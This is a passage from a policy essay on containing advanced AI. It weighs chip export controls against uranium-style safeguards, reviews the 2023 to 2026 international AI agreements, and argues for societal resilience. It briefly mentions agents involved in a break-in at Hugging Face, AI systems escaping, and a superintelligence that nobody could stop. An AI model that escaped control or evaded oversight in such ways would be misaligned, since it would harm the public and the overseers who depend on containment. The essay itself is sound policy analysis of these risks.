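The value of the extra months depends on how people use them. If a group of hospitals needed a year to repair its software and worked at a steady pace, it would have fixed a quarter of the flaws after three months and just over half after six and a half months. It could repair the most dangerous flaws first only if somebody gave it the restricted model, or a list of the flaws the model had found, at the start.

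### Why uranium is easier to count

Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to treat advanced chips like enriched uranium, because both are scarce, costly to make and possible to track. The International Atomic Energy Agency counts 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb. Its inspectors measure nuclear material and compare the results with the owner's records, so a careful measurement can reveal a theft. This kind of check would not reveal that someone had copied a model's weights, because the original stays in place.

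Every additional nuclear bomb needs more uranium, but copying an AI model doesn't require the large stock of chips used to train it. Bremmer and Suleyman pointed out that even if governments control the chips, they can do little to stop a trained model from spreading, because running it takes far fewer of them. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, also notes that AI may require heavy investment at first but that much of it is then fairly easy to replicate. It describes this as good news for the world's poorest regions. Those regions would lose some of that benefit if containment worked by keeping models scarce.

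A threshold based on chips also goes out of date. If developers made training three times as efficient every year, as in the example from Anthropic's policy, 760 chips could do in two years what takes

760 × 3 × 3 = 6,840 chips

today. Regulators would have to keep lowering the threshold, and would eventually be counting the chips of ordinary businesses. The uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this.

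Even so, Suleyman doesn't think nuclear weapons have ever been truly contained. In his 2024 essay, he pointed to the thousands of warheads still deployed and a long record of accidents and near misses.

### What states have agreed

In November 2023 the United States and China both signed the Bletchley Declaration, which recognised that AI could do catastrophic harm but set no limits. A year later Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. This does limit what the two countries may do with AI, but they have no agreed way to check each other's compliance.

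Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. Such alerts might have helped Hugging Face in July, when it investigated the break-in without knowing whose agents were responsible. But the signatories set no deadlines or common risk limits, as The Next Web reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

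Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework for managing AI risks within a year, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*). He had already called for a global AI watchdog in July 2023. If open-weight models stayed three months behind closed ones, they would overtake today's best closed models well before his new deadline.

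The last step of Amodei's September 2026 plan is also an agreement between democratic and authoritarian governments. "We owe it to humanity to try," he said of the plan (Chen, 2026, *Anthropic's CEO proposes a three-step plan to curb AI development*). Such an agreement would most need a ban on open weights. According to Mozilla, Washington debated a ban at home in the summer of 2026 and decided against one.

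### Containing China or containing AI?

The American rule on remote access has a numerical threshold, an agency to apply it and a consequence for data centres that ignore it, which makes it more complete than most industry proposals. But the threshold measures how much computing power Chinese companies receive, not whether a model is dangerous or its developer can contain it. A data centre needs a licence to serve even a careful Chinese developer on a large scale, while American developers may buy all the chips they can afford, however careless they are.

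Critics can object that chip controls contain a rival country more than a technology. BIS (2026) presented the rule as a way to stop foreign customers from getting around restrictions on American technology. Morrison Foerster places it in a longer effort to limit Chinese companies' access to computing power for both civilian and military AI.

Suleyman rejects treating technology as a Soviet-style adversary in Axios' *AI pioneer Mustafa Suleyman* (2023), though he thinks keeping it under human control will take a plan on the scale of the Cold War. A few months later he wrote that containing AI was neither geopolitical nor competitive. He and Bremmer had proposed that a third party police the choke points for both powers, whereas Washington now polices them alone. An essay in the NonZero Newsletter argues that AI calls for a change in foreign policy as large as Kennan's, but towards engaging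 China rather than confronting it.

Supporters of the controls can reply that the two aims overlap. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so slowing Chinese developers also slows the spread of models that nobody can withdraw after release. A longer lead would also let American companies spend more time on safety, if they chose to.

This reply is convincing for the next year or two. Over a longer period, the controls give China a strong reason to make its own advanced chips, which would remove the choke point, and little reason to accept inspections. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a way to involve China. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia secure its nuclear material because neither country wanted terrorists to get it. Washington could similarly urge Beijing to keep track of its own chips. Washington could also make safety measures, such as reporting escapes,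 a condition of the licences it grants, so that the controls depend at least partly on how a developer behaves.

### Would resilience be a better investment?

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the most neglected defence against AI risks is societal resilience, which is society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly, but think the slower pace at which people and organisations change will determine its effects.

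The delay calculation supports their emphasis on resilience. If holding back a hacking model gains only months, hospitals need repaired software, working backups and staff who can manage without computers within that time. These measures help against any attacker, whichever country the model came from, and they do not require China's consent. *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) has separate chapters on control and resilience. The resilience chapter covers monitoring of AI in society, incident response and infrastructure for AI agents.

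But slow organisational change also hinders defenders. A hospital has to test each repair and schedule it around patients, while a criminal gang can start using a downloaded model the same day. Hendrycks and colleagues believe that attackers have a strong advantage in bioterrorism and attacks on critical infrastructure. Backups would also be of little use against a superintelligence that nobody could stop.

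Suleyman's idea of containment includes some resilience, since in 2024 he wanted to limit AI's harmful effects as well as its spread. The disagreement is mostly about where to put money and attention. Resilience probably deserves the larger share for hacking, because people can repair software and open-weight models catch up within months. An engineered pandemic could kill millions before anyone had a vaccine, so the case for keeping expert virologist models off the open internet is much stronger, even if that only gains a year. Governments would still have to use that year to develop vaccines, improve ventilation and stockpile masks.
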